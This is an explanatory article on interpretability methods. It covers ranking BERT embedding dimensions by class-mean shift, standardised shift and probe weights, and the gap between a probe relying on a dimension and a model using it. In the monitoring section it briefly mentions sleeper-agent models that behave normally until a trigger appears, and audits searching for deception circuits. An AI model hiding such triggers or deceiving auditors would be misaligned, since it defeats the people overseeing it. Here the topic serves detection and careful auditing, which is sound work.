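# Latent dimensions that separate classes, and when one may be called a circuit

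## What does it mean to say that one dimension drives a classification?

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, that list into another, and so on until it produces an output. Interpretability researchers study what these internal lists contain and what the network does with them. They often begin by running the network on two classes of input, such as sentences with and without a negation, or requests that a chatbot refuses and requests that it answers. They record the same internal list for every input and look for the positions where the average value differs most between the classes. Usually a few positions stand out. A writer who says that one of them "drives" the classification, or calls it the network's "negation circuit", is claiming much more than a difference between two averages. How much more depends on whose classification the writer means and on what they mean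 by "drives".

### Vectors, coordinates and neurons

A representation, or embedding, is the list of numbers (a vector) that a model computes for an input at a given point in its processing. Each position in the list is a dimension, or coordinate. The positions are the same for every input, so a researcher can compare dimension 544 of one sentence with dimension 544 of another.

That number comes from a study of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT computes a vector of 768 numbers for each token (a word or a piece of a word). In *Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings*, Karwa and Singh (2025) averaged BERT's final vectors over all the tokens of a sentence to get one vector per sentence. They did this for pairs such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful", written by another language model. The values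 of dimension 544 were visibly higher for the negated sentences. This dimension is the example throughout.

Many papers would call dimension 544 a neuron. Strictly it is not one, and the reason lies in how a transformer, the type of network behind BERT and today's chatbots, builds its vectors. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, every layer adds to it twice (normalisation steps aside):

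new vector = old vector + output of the attention block + output of the MLP block

The attention block brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one token at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the list, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. The outputs of the nonlinear function are called neurons, or units. A coordinate of the residual stream, by contrast, is a running total to which every block so far has added. Older usage of "neuron" is looser. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) calls each of the 768 coordinates of a word's vector a neuron.

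### The score of a linear classifier

To find out whether a set of vectors contains some piece of information, researchers train a probe: a small classifier that takes the vector as its input and predicts the property in question. The model itself never uses the probe. In the simplest and most common form the probe is linear. For a vector x it computes a score

s(x) = w·x + b = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + … + w_768 x_768 + b

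where training has set the weights w and the constant b from labelled examples. If the score is above zero, the probe's verdict is "negated"; below zero, "not negated". The points where the score is exactly zero form the decision boundary. With two coordinates that boundary would be a straight line, and with 768 it is the higher-dimensional equivalent, a flat surface called a hyperplane.

Because the score is a sum, one can split it up by dimension. Let m be the average vector over some reference set, usually the training examples. Subtracting the score of the average vector from the score of x makes b drop out and leaves

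s(x) − s(m) = w_1(x_1 − m_1) + … + w_768(x_768 − m_768)

Each term w_j(x_j − m_j) is the contribution of dimension j. It is the coordinate's deviation from its average, multiplied by the classifier's weight on that dimension.

Suppose the probe gives dimension 544 a weight of 2, and the coordinate averages 0.1 but is 0.4 for one sentence. Its contribution is then 2 × (0.4 − 0.1) = 0.6. If the average vector scores −0.2 and the other 767 dimensions together contribute −0.1, the total is 0.3, and the probe classifies the sentence as "negated". If dimension 544 is set back to its average, the total falls to −0.3 and the classification flips. We can fairly say that dimension 544 drives the classification for this probe and this sentence. If its weight were zero, the dimension would contribute nothing, however far the coordinate moved from its average.

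In this formula, a coordinate's contribution does not depend on its units. If a change of scale makes the coordinate's values ten times larger, the weight that yields the same score is ten times smaller. The contribution does depend on the reference set, so the same coordinate in the same sentence will usually get a different contribution if we measure it from the average of the non-negated sentences instead of the average of all sentences.

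The same expression appears in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, a widely used method for dividing a prediction among its inputs. SHAP is based on the Shapley value from game theory. If the coordinates are revealed one at a time, the Shapley value of coordinate j is the change in the expected score when x_j is revealed, averaged over every possible order. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives a short proof for the linear case. If the coordinates are statistically independent, revealing x_j replaces m_j with x_j in the sum, so the expected score changes by w_j(x_j − m_j) whichever coordinates were revealed before it. The average over orders is therefore the same amount.

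The coordinates of an embedding are rarely independent, though, so revealing one changes what we should expect of the others. This way of counting can therefore credit a coordinate that has zero weight with the effects of other coordinates. The plain subtraction above doesn't assume independence. It describes what the classifier does with the numbers, and that is what "contribution" means from here on.

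### The probe's boundary and the model's own

The classifier described so far is a probe that the researcher trains on BERT's frozen embeddings. Training the probe adjusts w and b and leaves BERT's weights unchanged. BERT itself was trained to fill in missing words, not to sort sentences by negation.

A model also separates classes without a probe, as when a chatbot refuses some requests and answers others. At the end of the network, this separation is linear. A language model multiplies its last vector by a matrix to get one score for each possible next token, so the difference between two tokens' scores is a weighted sum of coordinates, and the contribution formula applies with weights the model learned. At an earlier layer, no fixed set of weights gives this difference. The vector still has to pass through the remaining attention and MLP blocks, which are nonlinear and mix in information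 from other tokens, so the effect of raising one coordinate depends on the rest of the input. The model still has a boundary at that layer, made up of the vectors for which the remaining layers would give the two tokens equal scores, but it is generally curved and can't be described by a list of weights. A probe on the same layer draws a flat boundary and is trained without using the later layers, so its boundary may differ from the model's.

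People most easily confuse a probe's dependence on a dimension with the model's when they experiment on the probe. Suppose a researcher takes the stored embedding of a negated sentence, sets dimension 544 to its average value, and sees the probe's classification flip. This shows that the probe depends on dimension 544. But BERT had already produced the embedding before the change, and the researcher could repeat the experiment with only the stored embeddings and the probe. The result therefore can't show how BERT computed the vector, or whether anything inside BERT uses that coordinate.

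The probe's boundary still matters. Many working systems, such as some spam filters, consist of a small classifier on top of frozen embeddings. In these systems the small classifier determines the output, so its weights are the ones to examine to find which dimensions drive the classification.

A linear probe can detect information that the model does not use. A vector can hold what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later step reads, and a linear probe can detect this as well as anything else. The probe can also rely on something that merely accompanies the property of interest, as word frequency accompanies part of speech. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, records the view that a linear probe reveals features that the model uses, while a more complex probe may infer features that it does not use. The concern about complex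 probes is reasonable, but these two problems weaken the claim about linear ones.

*What do your logits know?* (2026) distinguishes information that is available in a representation from information that is causally used. Antverg and Belinkov call these encoded and used information. For individual neurons, they propose a demanding standard of use, under which modifying the neurons should change the model's prediction for the attribute in question and for no other attribute.

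### Four claims about one coordinate

"Dimension 544 drives negation" can therefore mean at least four things. In order of rising strength:

1. The dimension shifts between the classes. Dimension 544 has a higher average over negated sentences than over the others. To establish this a researcher needs only the recorded vectors, and no classifier.
2. A classifier relies on the dimension. A probe for negation gives dimension 544 a substantial weight, and its verdicts change when someone alters that coordinate in its input. This is a fact about one probe. Another probe on the same embeddings may spread its weights differently.
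3. The model uses the dimension. Someone alters dimension 544 while BERT is running, and BERT's own predictions change where they hinge on negation. It might, for example, start to fill the gap in "The project is not successful, so the investors are ___" with "happy".
4. The dimension is a dedicated circuit. BERT needs dimension 544 to handle negation, and dimension 544 does little else. Since a circuit consists of components together with the connections between them, a single coordinate is at most one part of one, and the claim also requires an account of what writes to the coordinate and what reads it.

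A classifier's reliance on dimension 544 does not show that BERT uses it. Karwa and Singh averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a sentence. They computed this average after BERT had run, so BERT cannot be using its 544th coordinate. BERT predicts each missing word from the vector at that word's own position. Whether it uses dimension 544 is therefore a question about coordinate 544 of the separate token vectors, which is distinct from the averaged coordinate even if the two are closely related.

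The claims are ordered by strength of evidence, but a stronger claim does not always imply the weaker ones. For example, a model may use a coordinate that a particular probe gave no weight, perhaps because a second coordinate carried the same information and the probe's training put the weight on that one instead.

Causal claims in general have a similar ordering. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Its rungs are association (does A go together with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (for this input, would changing A have changed B?). Evidence from a lower rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The paper's worked example is refusal. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse, a researcher may conclude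 that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may report that effect for the conditions tested, but may not call the layer *the* refusal mechanism.

A shift between class means is an association. A probe's reliance on a coordinate is also only associational evidence about the model. It is easily mistaken for causal evidence because the researcher does intervene, but on the probe rather than the model.

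Loose wording makes these slips hard to spot. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than their methods supported. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its findings, and they single out verbs such as "encodes".

The verb "represents" is no safer, because its definition is disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a work of philosophy, discusses criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, including that the system must use the information to perform its task and that the activations could misrepresent the property. By those criteria, dimension 544 would represent negation only if BERT used it to perform its task and it could be wrong, for example by having a high value for a sentence without negation. The paper objects that tying the definition to a task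 makes statements about representation less general, and it also drops the misrepresentation criterion. It is therefore safer to state which of the four claims one means than to rely on the verb.

### Monitoring, editing, certifying

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to read radiology reports, and the model must distinguish "no sign of a fracture" from "sign of a fracture". The hospital's engineers have found one coordinate that tends to be higher for negated sentences, but they know nothing else about it.

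Someone might use the coordinate as a monitor that raises an alarm when a report contains a negation and the coordinate stays low. This use requires the least of the coordinate, which only has to encode information about negation, whether or not the model uses it. Barez and colleagues give the example of "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears. A simple linear detector can flag the triggered state even if nobody knows what the model does with that information. But the coordinate must also track negation in new reports. If it was actually tracking sentence length in the test sentences, the monitor will fail on long reports without any error message.

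Editing the model also requires that later layers use the coordinate to handle negation. Raising the coordinate to make the model handle negations better has no effect if no later layer uses it, and if later layers use it for another purpose, the edit interferes with that purpose.

Mistaking a dimension for a dedicated circuit is riskiest in certification. An auditor who removes the coordinate and then declares that the model can no longer tell negated findings from positive ones is assuming that this information has no other route through the network. That assumption is a large part of what "dedicated circuit" means. When an audit searches for a dangerous mechanism and finds none, Barez and colleagues recommend stating what was searched. For example, the auditor would report finding no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than simply no deception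 circuit.

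## How are dimensions ranked by the shift between class means?

To rank dimensions by how much they shift between two classes, a researcher needs labelled examples, access to the model's vectors and very little computation. The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on examples of both classes and record the same vector for each. It might be the output of layer 7 at one word, or the average of the last layer over a whole sentence.
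2. Average the vectors within each class, coordinate by coordinate. For BERT this gives two lists of 768 averages.
3. Subtract one list from the other.
4. Sort the dimensions by the size of the difference, ignoring its sign.

Antverg and Belinkov call this ranking Probeless, because it doesn't require a probe. Their formula also handles properties with more than two values, such as a grammatical gender that can be masculine, feminine or neuter. Let q(z) be the average vector of all words that have the value z. Then

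r = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|

where the sum runs over all pairs of values z and z′, and the bars stand for the absolute value of each coordinate separately. The result r is a list with one number per dimension, and the dimension with the largest number comes first. For a property with only two values, the formula gives the same order as the four steps.

The top of such a list reflects more than noise. Antverg and Belinkov ranked the dimensions of multilingual BERT for grammatical properties in nine languages. At layer 7, the lists for grammatical number in Spanish and French shared 70 of their first 100 dimensions, while two random selections of 100 would share about 13.

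*Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) gives the Probeless score as the average for a concept minus the average for everything else, without the absolute value. Under this formula, a dimension whose value drops sharply for the concept ranks at the bottom, even if it separates the classes very well.

### Raw shift and standardised shift

A large difference between two averages can go together with a poor separation of the classes. Take three invented dimensions, and suppose that their values follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution with the same spread in both classes:

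| Dimension | Mean, class 1 | Mean, class 2 | Standard deviation within a class | Raw shift | Cohen's d | Best accuracy with one threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | 55% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 84% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 69% |

By raw shift the order is A, C, B. Cohen's d, the standardised shift, reverses it:

d = (mean of class 2 − mean of class 1) / s

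Here s is the pooled standard deviation within the classes. For two classes of equal size, s² is the average of the two variances.

The accuracies in the last column follow from d. With equal spreads and equally many examples of each class, the best single threshold lies halfway between the means, so each mean is d/2 standard deviations from it. The share of examples on the correct side is then Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies less than x standard deviations above its mean. For dimension A, the threshold is 11 and each mean is one unit away, or an eighth of a standard deviation. Φ(0.125) is about 0.55, so sorting inputs by dimension A alone is correct about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

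The raw ranking also depends on units. If we divide all values of A by ten, its raw shift falls to 0.2 and it moves from first place to last, while its d remains 0.25. MeanSelect, which Fan and colleagues propose in an appendix, corrects for units by dividing the difference between the means by the range of the dimension's values for the concept. That range depends only on the two most extreme inputs, so the standard deviation is more stable.

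Still, raw shifts are useful because a model's later layers receive the raw values, and a change of 2 in a coordinate affects the next multiplication more than a change of 0.4 if the weights are similar. Antverg and Belinkov found that in most of their tests on multilingual BERT, interventions guided by the raw ranking altered the intended attribute more effectively than those guided by probes.

Cohen's d has recently served as a way to pick out neurons connected with safety. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, gave language models equal numbers of harmful and harmless queries and recorded the activations in the MLP blocks. They called a unit a "safety neuron" if it met either of two conditions:

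- its d, harmful minus harmless, was above 1.0;
- its raw shift was more than two standard deviations above the average shift of the units in its layer.

A unit with a d just above 1 resembles dimension C. If its values are normally distributed, it sorts about 69% of the queries correctly, which is a modest basis for the name. The second condition compares a unit only with others in its layer. If the shifts in a layer were normally distributed, about 2% of the units would qualify, however small the shifts were. Liang and colleagues added Cohen's d because a single extreme query can inflate a raw average. But since either condition is enough, a unit with an inflated average can still qualify under the second. Requiring both would exclude more of these units, and the paper's main text describes the selected units as having both properties. Both conditions also exclude units whose values are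 lower for harmful queries. The rule is a reasonable way to list candidates, but it measures only how activations differ between two sets of queries.

### Paired sentences and mutual information

Cohen's d treats the two classes as separate groups of examples. When the examples come in pairs, such as "The project is successful" and "The project is not successful", a researcher can first subtract the dimension's value for one sentence from its value for the other. This removes much of the variation that comes from the subject of the sentence.

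The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks for a shift in one dimension at a time. Suppose five pairs give the differences 0.3, 0.1, −0.05, 0.4 and 0.2 (negated minus plain). They are ranked by absolute size, from −0.05 with rank 1 to 0.4 with rank 5. The test statistic W is the sum of the ranks of the positive differences, here 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 14. The largest possible sum is 15, and W would average 7.5 if the signs were random. The test converts W into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the differences were symmetric around zero. Here the p-value is 0.125, because there are only five pairs. With a thousand pairs, even a slight but consistent shift yields a tiny p-value.

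A small p-value therefore indicates that a shift is consistent, but is weak evidence that the dimension separates the classes well. For example, if a dimension varies across subjects with a standard deviation of 1 and negation always adds exactly 0.1, every difference is positive and W is at its maximum. Yet d is only 0.1, and the best threshold classifies 52% of single sentences correctly.

Mutual information measures how much a dimension's value reduces our uncertainty about the class. For a value x and a class y,

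I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))]

where the sum runs over all combinations of x and y. Since the values are continuous, researchers usually sort them into bins first. Suppose there are two bins, "high" and "low", and that 80% of negated sentences but only 20% of the others fall into "high". With equally many sentences of each kind and logarithms to base 2, the mutual information is 0.28 bits, out of a maximum of 1 bit. Unlike a comparison of means, this measure also picks up differences in shape. A dimension that stays near zero for plain sentences and is either strongly positive or strongly negative for negated ones can have the same average in both classes and still carry a good deal of information about the class.

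### Rankings taken from a probe

The measures so far look at each dimension separately. A probe receives all dimensions together, so its weights offer a different way to rank them. Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, trained a linear probe by minimising

−Σ log P(correct label) + λ₁ Σ |w_j| + λ₂ Σ w_j²

The first sum runs over the training examples and is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. The other two penalise large weights. The probe is called L1-regularised, or Lasso, with only the λ₁ term and L2-regularised, or Ridge, with only the λ₂ term. It is called an elastic net with both.

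The choice of penalty matters most when dimensions duplicate each other. Suppose two dimensions always have the same value and the probe needs a combined weight of 2. The L2 penalty is 2² + 0² = 4 if one dimension gets all the weight, but 1² + 1² = 2 if they share it equally, so L2 favours equal weights and both dimensions end up in the middle of the ranking. The L1 penalty is 2 either way. As soon as one dimension is slightly more useful, L1 tends to give it all the weight, and the other drops to the bottom. Dalvi and colleagues chose the elastic net, which combines the two penalties, because they expected to find both single specialised neurons and groups of related ones.

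The method sorts the weights for each label by absolute size, then takes the fewest neurons that together make up a small percentage of the total weight. It raises that percentage step by step and ranks neurons by the order in which they first appear. If four weights are 5, 3, 1 and 1, the first neuron accounts for 50% of the total, and the first two for 80%.

Weights also depend on units, but in the opposite direction to raw shifts. If dimensions A, B and C in the table were independent, the best weight for each would be its shift divided by its variance, which is about 0.03 for A, 10 for B and 1 for C. B needs a large weight partly because its values are small, and the penalties discourage large weights. Rescaling all dimensions to the same spread before training avoids this problem.

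Another method builds the list one dimension at a time. Lucas Torroba Hennigen and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and Antverg and Belinkov call it Gaussian. The researcher models the vectors of each class as a multivariate normal distribution. The first dimension on the list is the one that best predicts the labels on its own, and each later one is the dimension that adds most to those already chosen. The researcher needs to fit the distributions only once, because the distribution for any subset of dimensions follows directly from the full one. A dimension that repeats one already on the list adds nothing, so it comes late, whereas Probeless would place the two side by side. The method is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an earlier choice, so it can miss a pair of dimensions that are informative only together. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, so an exact search over 768 dimensions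 is impractical. The method also works badly for dimensions whose values are far from normally distributed.

### Comparing the rankings

The usual way to judge a ranking is to train a classifier on only the highest-ranked dimensions and measure its accuracy. Fan and colleagues did this for parts of speech in BERT, with equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so that guessing would give 50%. Randomly chosen dimensions gave most of the accuracy that the top-ranked ones did. With 30 of the 768 dimensions, the Probeless ranking reached 92%, L1 93% and L2 95%, while random selection reached 81%. With 100 dimensions, the rankings reached between 95% and 98%, and random selection reached 92%.

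Dalvi and colleagues had found something similar in older recurrent networks, trained for translation and for language modelling. For English parts of speech in the translation model, a probe with access to all neurons was right 93.5% of the time. When they kept only the top 10% of neurons active and set the rest to zero, the same probe scored 69.8%. With only the bottom 10% active, it scored 15.8%. Part of this gap follows from the method, because the bottom neurons are the ones to which that probe gave little weight. When they trained a new probe on each group, the top 10% gave 89.1% and the bottom 10% gave 80.6%. So the ranking does place more informative neurons higher, but the bottom neurons also hold a lot of information. How much they hold depends on the model and the property. For German parts of speech in the language model, new probes scored 87.2% on the top 10% and 41.7% on the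 bottom 10%.

Accuracy also mixes up the quality of a ranking with the quality of the classifier used to test it. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two by combining each ranking with both a linear and a Gaussian classifier. They tested 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, and added random and reversed rankings for comparison. In slightly under half of the cases, every ranking did better than random and random did better than every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the others, one classifier did better with a random or even a reversed ranking than the other did with its best ranking. Some of the Gaussian classifier's success came from memorising which word has which label. The linear classifier did better on small sets when it used the Gaussian ranking instead of the one derived from its own weights.

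Fan and colleagues therefore evaluated the methods by how well they agreed with each other. They compared the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons from six methods: Probeless, the Gaussian method, the three kinds of linear probe, and a method that checks how often a neuron's high values coincide with the concept. They measured overlap as the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on either. In BERT, Probeless had the highest average overlap with the other methods, 0.27, just ahead of the elastic net probe at 0.26. The Gaussian method had 0.09 and a random list 0.02. An overlap of 0.27 means that two lists of 50 share about 21 neurons. The paper's abstract reports agreement of over 60%, but that figure applies to the most similar pairs, such as Probeless and the elastic net probe at BERT's first layer.

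Agreement between methods is weak evidence that a ranking is correct. Fan and colleagues warn that methods which always produce similar lists can outvote a different and perhaps better one. Three of their six methods are the same linear probe with different penalties. Since all six look for neurons whose values correlate with a label, they can all rank a neuron highly even if the model never uses it.

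### How dimension 544 came first for negation

Karwa and Singh combined several of these measures into one score. They had Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,000 sentence pairs for each of nine linguistic properties, and added a control set of unrelated sentences paired at random. The order within pairs had to be consistent, for example with the negated sentence always second, so that positive and negative differences wouldn't cancel out. Early batches broke this rule, so the researchers added ordering instructions to the prompt and checked a sample by hand.

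For each of the 768 dimensions they computed three quantities. The first was the p-value of the Wilcoxon test, and the second was mutual information with ten bins. The third came from recursive feature elimination, in which one trains a linear classifier, discards the dimensions with the smallest weights and repeats until 20 are left. Those 20 received the absolute value of their weight, and all others received zero. The Embedding Dimension Importance (EDI) score is a weighted sum:

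EDI = 0.6 × (−log p) + 0.2 × mutual information + 0.2 × |weight|

Before adding the quantities, they rescaled each one so that the lowest dimension scored 0 and the highest scored 1. They gave the Wilcoxon test the largest weight because it had strongly predicted importance in their trials.

For negation, dimension 544 scored 0.9987, well ahead of dimension 251 with 0.9277. Because of the rescaling, a score this high means that dimension 544 was at or very near the top on all three measures. The shift may still be small in absolute terms, and scores for different properties are hard to compare. For example, the best dimension for synonyms scored 0.88 and the best for intensifiers ("easy" against "surprisingly easy") scored 0.89, but a classifier with all 768 dimensions could tell the two sentences apart 74% of the time for synonyms and 99% for intensifiers.

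Karwa and Singh did not correct for the number of dimensions tested because they used p-values only as weights. This is defensible for ranking the dimensions. The simplest correction multiplies every p-value by 768, which subtracts the same constant from every −log p, and the rescaling removes that constant (except where a corrected p-value reaches its ceiling of 1). But without a correction, they can't say how many dimensions shift more than chance would produce among 768 candidates. Two studies of TabPFN, a model for tabular data, did correct for the number of tests. Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for the neuron most closely tied to a single medical diagnosis in each of four prediction tasks, and after correction the best candidate was significant in only two. Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner (2026), in *ConceptTracer*, compared each neuron's mutual information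 before and after shuffling the labels, and under 1% of neurons passed the corrected tests.

To check the EDI score, Karwa and Singh trained classifiers to tell the first sentence of a pair from the second. They added dimensions in order of their score until accuracy reached 95% of what all 768 dimensions gave. They also tried the 100 lowest-scoring dimensions, and the top 25 dimensions for each of the other properties. The results for BERT were:

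| Property | Accuracy, all 768 dimensions | Dimensions needed for 95% of that | Accuracy, lowest 100 | Best accuracy with another set's top 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality ("is" / "could be") | 99.8% | 4 | 59.8% | 96.5% (tense) |
| Polarity ("passed" / "failed") | 97.8% | 8 | 55.8% | 89.5% (negation) |
| Quantity ("two" / "several") | 100% | 9 | 64.3% | 90.3% (intensifier) |
| Negation | 99.3% | 11 | 58.0% | 91.0% (tense) |
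| Tense | 99.8% | 11 | 46.3% | 91.5% (control) |
| Intensifier | 99.3% | 19 | 51.5% | 85.5% (quantity) |
| Definiteness ("the" / "a") | 94.5% | 25 | 54.3% | 84.3% (intensifier) |
| Voice (active / passive) | 100% | 30 | 52.0% | 84.0% (definiteness) |
| Synonym | 74.0% | 392 | 46.3% | 61.8% (quantity) |

For most properties, a few dozen dimensions or fewer are enough. Synonyms are the exception, as expected, since neither word in a pair naturally comes first. The number also varies between models. Negation needed 6 dimensions in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and 26 in MPNet, another model that produces sentence vectors. Voice needed 1 in GPT-2 and 263 in MPNet.

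The results for tense make it hard to accept Karwa and Singh's claim that high-scoring dimensions are specific to their property. They base this claim on the generally lower accuracy in the last column. The control pairs were unrelated sentences in random order, so their "top 25" dimensions are close to an arbitrary selection. Yet these 25 dimensions separated present from past tense with 91.5% accuracy. The lowest 100 dimensions did no better than chance, but that is a lenient comparison, because Karwa and Singh chose them for showing almost no difference. An arbitrary selection will include many dimensions that shift a little, and together these can be enough to separate the tenses.

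The same applies to negation. The published top-ten lists for negation and tense share no dimensions, yet the 25 best dimensions for tense identified the negated sentence 91% of the time. Dimension 544 also ranks sixth for synonyms, with a score of 0.66. The case for calling it special would be stronger if removing it did damage that removing other dimensions did not. Karwa and Singh left that experiment to future work and suggested setting high-scoring dimensions to their average to see what information is lost.

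## Does the dimension that shifts most carry the classifier's decision?

The dimension that shifts most may contribute little to the classifier's decision. In a linear classifier, each dimension contributes w_j(x_j − m_j), and the best weight w_j depends on how the dimension varies with the others, which the shift between class means doesn't measure. Dimension 544 could therefore have the largest shift and still get a weight near zero from a good negation classifier, and a dimension with no shift could get one of the largest weights.

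### The linear discriminant

One can calculate the best weights exactly in a simple case. Suppose the vectors of plain sentences follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ₀, and those of negated sentences follow one with mean μ₁. Both have the same covariance matrix Σ, a table with the variance of each dimension on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of dimensions elsewhere. Apart from a constant that is the same for both classes, the logarithm of the probability density of x in class k is

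−½ (x − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ_k)

If both classes are equally common, the best guess is the class with the higher density. Subtract the expression for class 0 from the one for class 1. The part that is quadratic in x is the same in both, so it cancels and leaves

(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + constant

This is a linear score w·x + b with the weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Statisticians call this method linear discriminant analysis (LDA). Under these assumptions, no other classifier makes fewer errors on average. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that a logistic-regression probe, the most common kind, has the same ideal weights for classes that meet these assumptions. A probe trained on few examples can still learn different weights.

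The weights are the shifts multiplied by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix. If the dimensions are uncorrelated, each weight is the shift divided by the variance, as for dimensions A, B and C in the earlier table. If they also all have the same variance, the weights are proportional to the shifts, so the two rankings agree. With any other covariance matrix, the rankings can agree only by coincidence, for example when two correlated dimensions have equal variances and shift by the same amount.

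### Two dimensions that share noise

Take two dimensions that each have a variance of 1 within the classes and a correlation of 0.8. Perhaps the topic of the sentence pushes both up or down together. Then

Σ⁻¹ = (1/0.36) × [1, −0.8; −0.8, 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. Suppose first that negation raises dimension 1 by 1 and leaves dimension 2 unchanged, a shift of (1, 0). The weights are

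w₁ = (1 × 1 − 0.8 × 0) / 0.36 = 2.78

w₂ = (−0.8 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 0.36 = −2.22

Dimension 2 gets a large weight because it predicts part of the noise in dimension 1. The classifier in effect computes x₁ − 0.8x₂, which removes that part. The shift of 1 remains, but the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.6, so the classes overlap less.

A dimension with the same mean in both classes can still decide individual cases. Suppose the class means are (0, 0) for plain sentences and (1, 0) for negated ones, so a ranking by shift would put dimension 2 last. Contributions are measured from the midpoint (0.5, 0), where the score is zero. For a plain sentence with the values (1.4, 1.5), dimension 1 contributes 2.78 × 0.9 = 2.5 and dimension 2 contributes −2.22 × 1.5 = −3.33. The total is −0.83, so the classifier correctly outputs "not negated". Setting dimension 2 to its average of 0 raises the score to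 2.5 and flips the classification.

Now suppose that negation raises dimension 1 by 1 and dimension 2 by 0.8. The same calculation gives

w₁ = (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) / 0.36 = 1

w₂ = (−0.8 + 0.8) / 0.36 = 0

The classifier ignores dimension 2 although it shifts strongly. Its shift is exactly what one would predict from dimension 1 and the correlation, so once x₁ is known, x₂ adds nothing about the class. On its own it would still be useful:

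| Shift | Weights | Accuracy, dimension 1 alone | Accuracy, dimension 2 alone | Accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2.78, −2.22) | 69% | 50% | 80% |
| (1, 0.8) | (1, 0) | 69% | 66% | 69% |

### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train classifiers on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a case in which one channel records a brain signal plus the heartbeat and a second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, which gives both equally strong weights. Anyone who reads the weights as a map of brain activity will wrongly conclude that both channels contain the brain signal.

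They therefore distinguish two lists of numbers, the filter and the pattern. The filter is the classifier's weights, which specify how to combine the channels to recover the signal. The pattern shows which channels the signal appears in, and how strongly. Someone building a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient needs a good filter, while a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern.

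One can compute the pattern from the filter. For a single score s = w·x,

a = Σ_x w / Var(s)

where Σ_x is the covariance matrix of all the data, both classes together. Each entry of a is the covariance between one channel and the score, divided by the variance of the score. For LDA weights, the pattern is proportional to the difference between the class means. In the two cases above it is proportional to (1, 0) and (1, 0.8), the original shifts. The trained classifier thus adds nothing to what the class means already show about where the classes differ. With other classifiers, such as penalised ones, the match is only approximate.

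Haufe and colleagues simulated 64-channel data to test how misleading filters can be. They placed a signal in two areas and a stronger distractor in two areas, one of which overlapped with the signal. The weights of a logistic-regression classifier correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44. An L1 penalty raised this to 0.65 and an L2 penalty to 0.76, while the patterns computed from the same classifiers reached 0.96 to 0.99. All three filters consistently gave large weights to the area that contained only the distractor across 100 simulated datasets, so a significance test on the weights would not have exposed the error.

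A sparse filter is no easier to interpret. The weights (1, 0) in the second case above are as sparse as possible, but both dimensions shift between the classes.

In the same simulation, each channel's covariance with the class label, which is proportional to the raw shift, recovered the pattern as well as the converted filters did. The correlation with the label, which takes the spread into account as standardised shifts like Cohen's d do, reached 0.87 and understated the signal where the distractor added variance. Standardising can still help when a large artefact correlates slightly with the class by chance, because the artefact may then have the largest raw shift.

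Language models show a similar gap between filters and patterns. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) describes 150 probes trained on vectors from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, taken from runs in which the models reasoned step by step. The probes had to predict whether copying a vector into a run without such reasoning would produce the right answer. The median cosine (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) between the pattern and the mean difference was 0.99 in both models. Between the filter weights and the pattern, it was 0.30 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen.

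### The case for mean differences

Ranking dimensions by mean difference can still be preferable to ranking them by weight, because it requires no training or choice of penalty and is usually much more stable.

Weights are least stable for dimensions that nearly duplicate each other. Suppose two dimensions have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, and both shift by exactly 1. The ideal weights are about (0.5, 0.5). With 100 sentences per class, a researcher might easily measure the shifts as 1.01 and 0.99. These 1% errors triple the first weight and make the second negative, giving (1.5, −0.5), even if the covariance matrix is exactly right.

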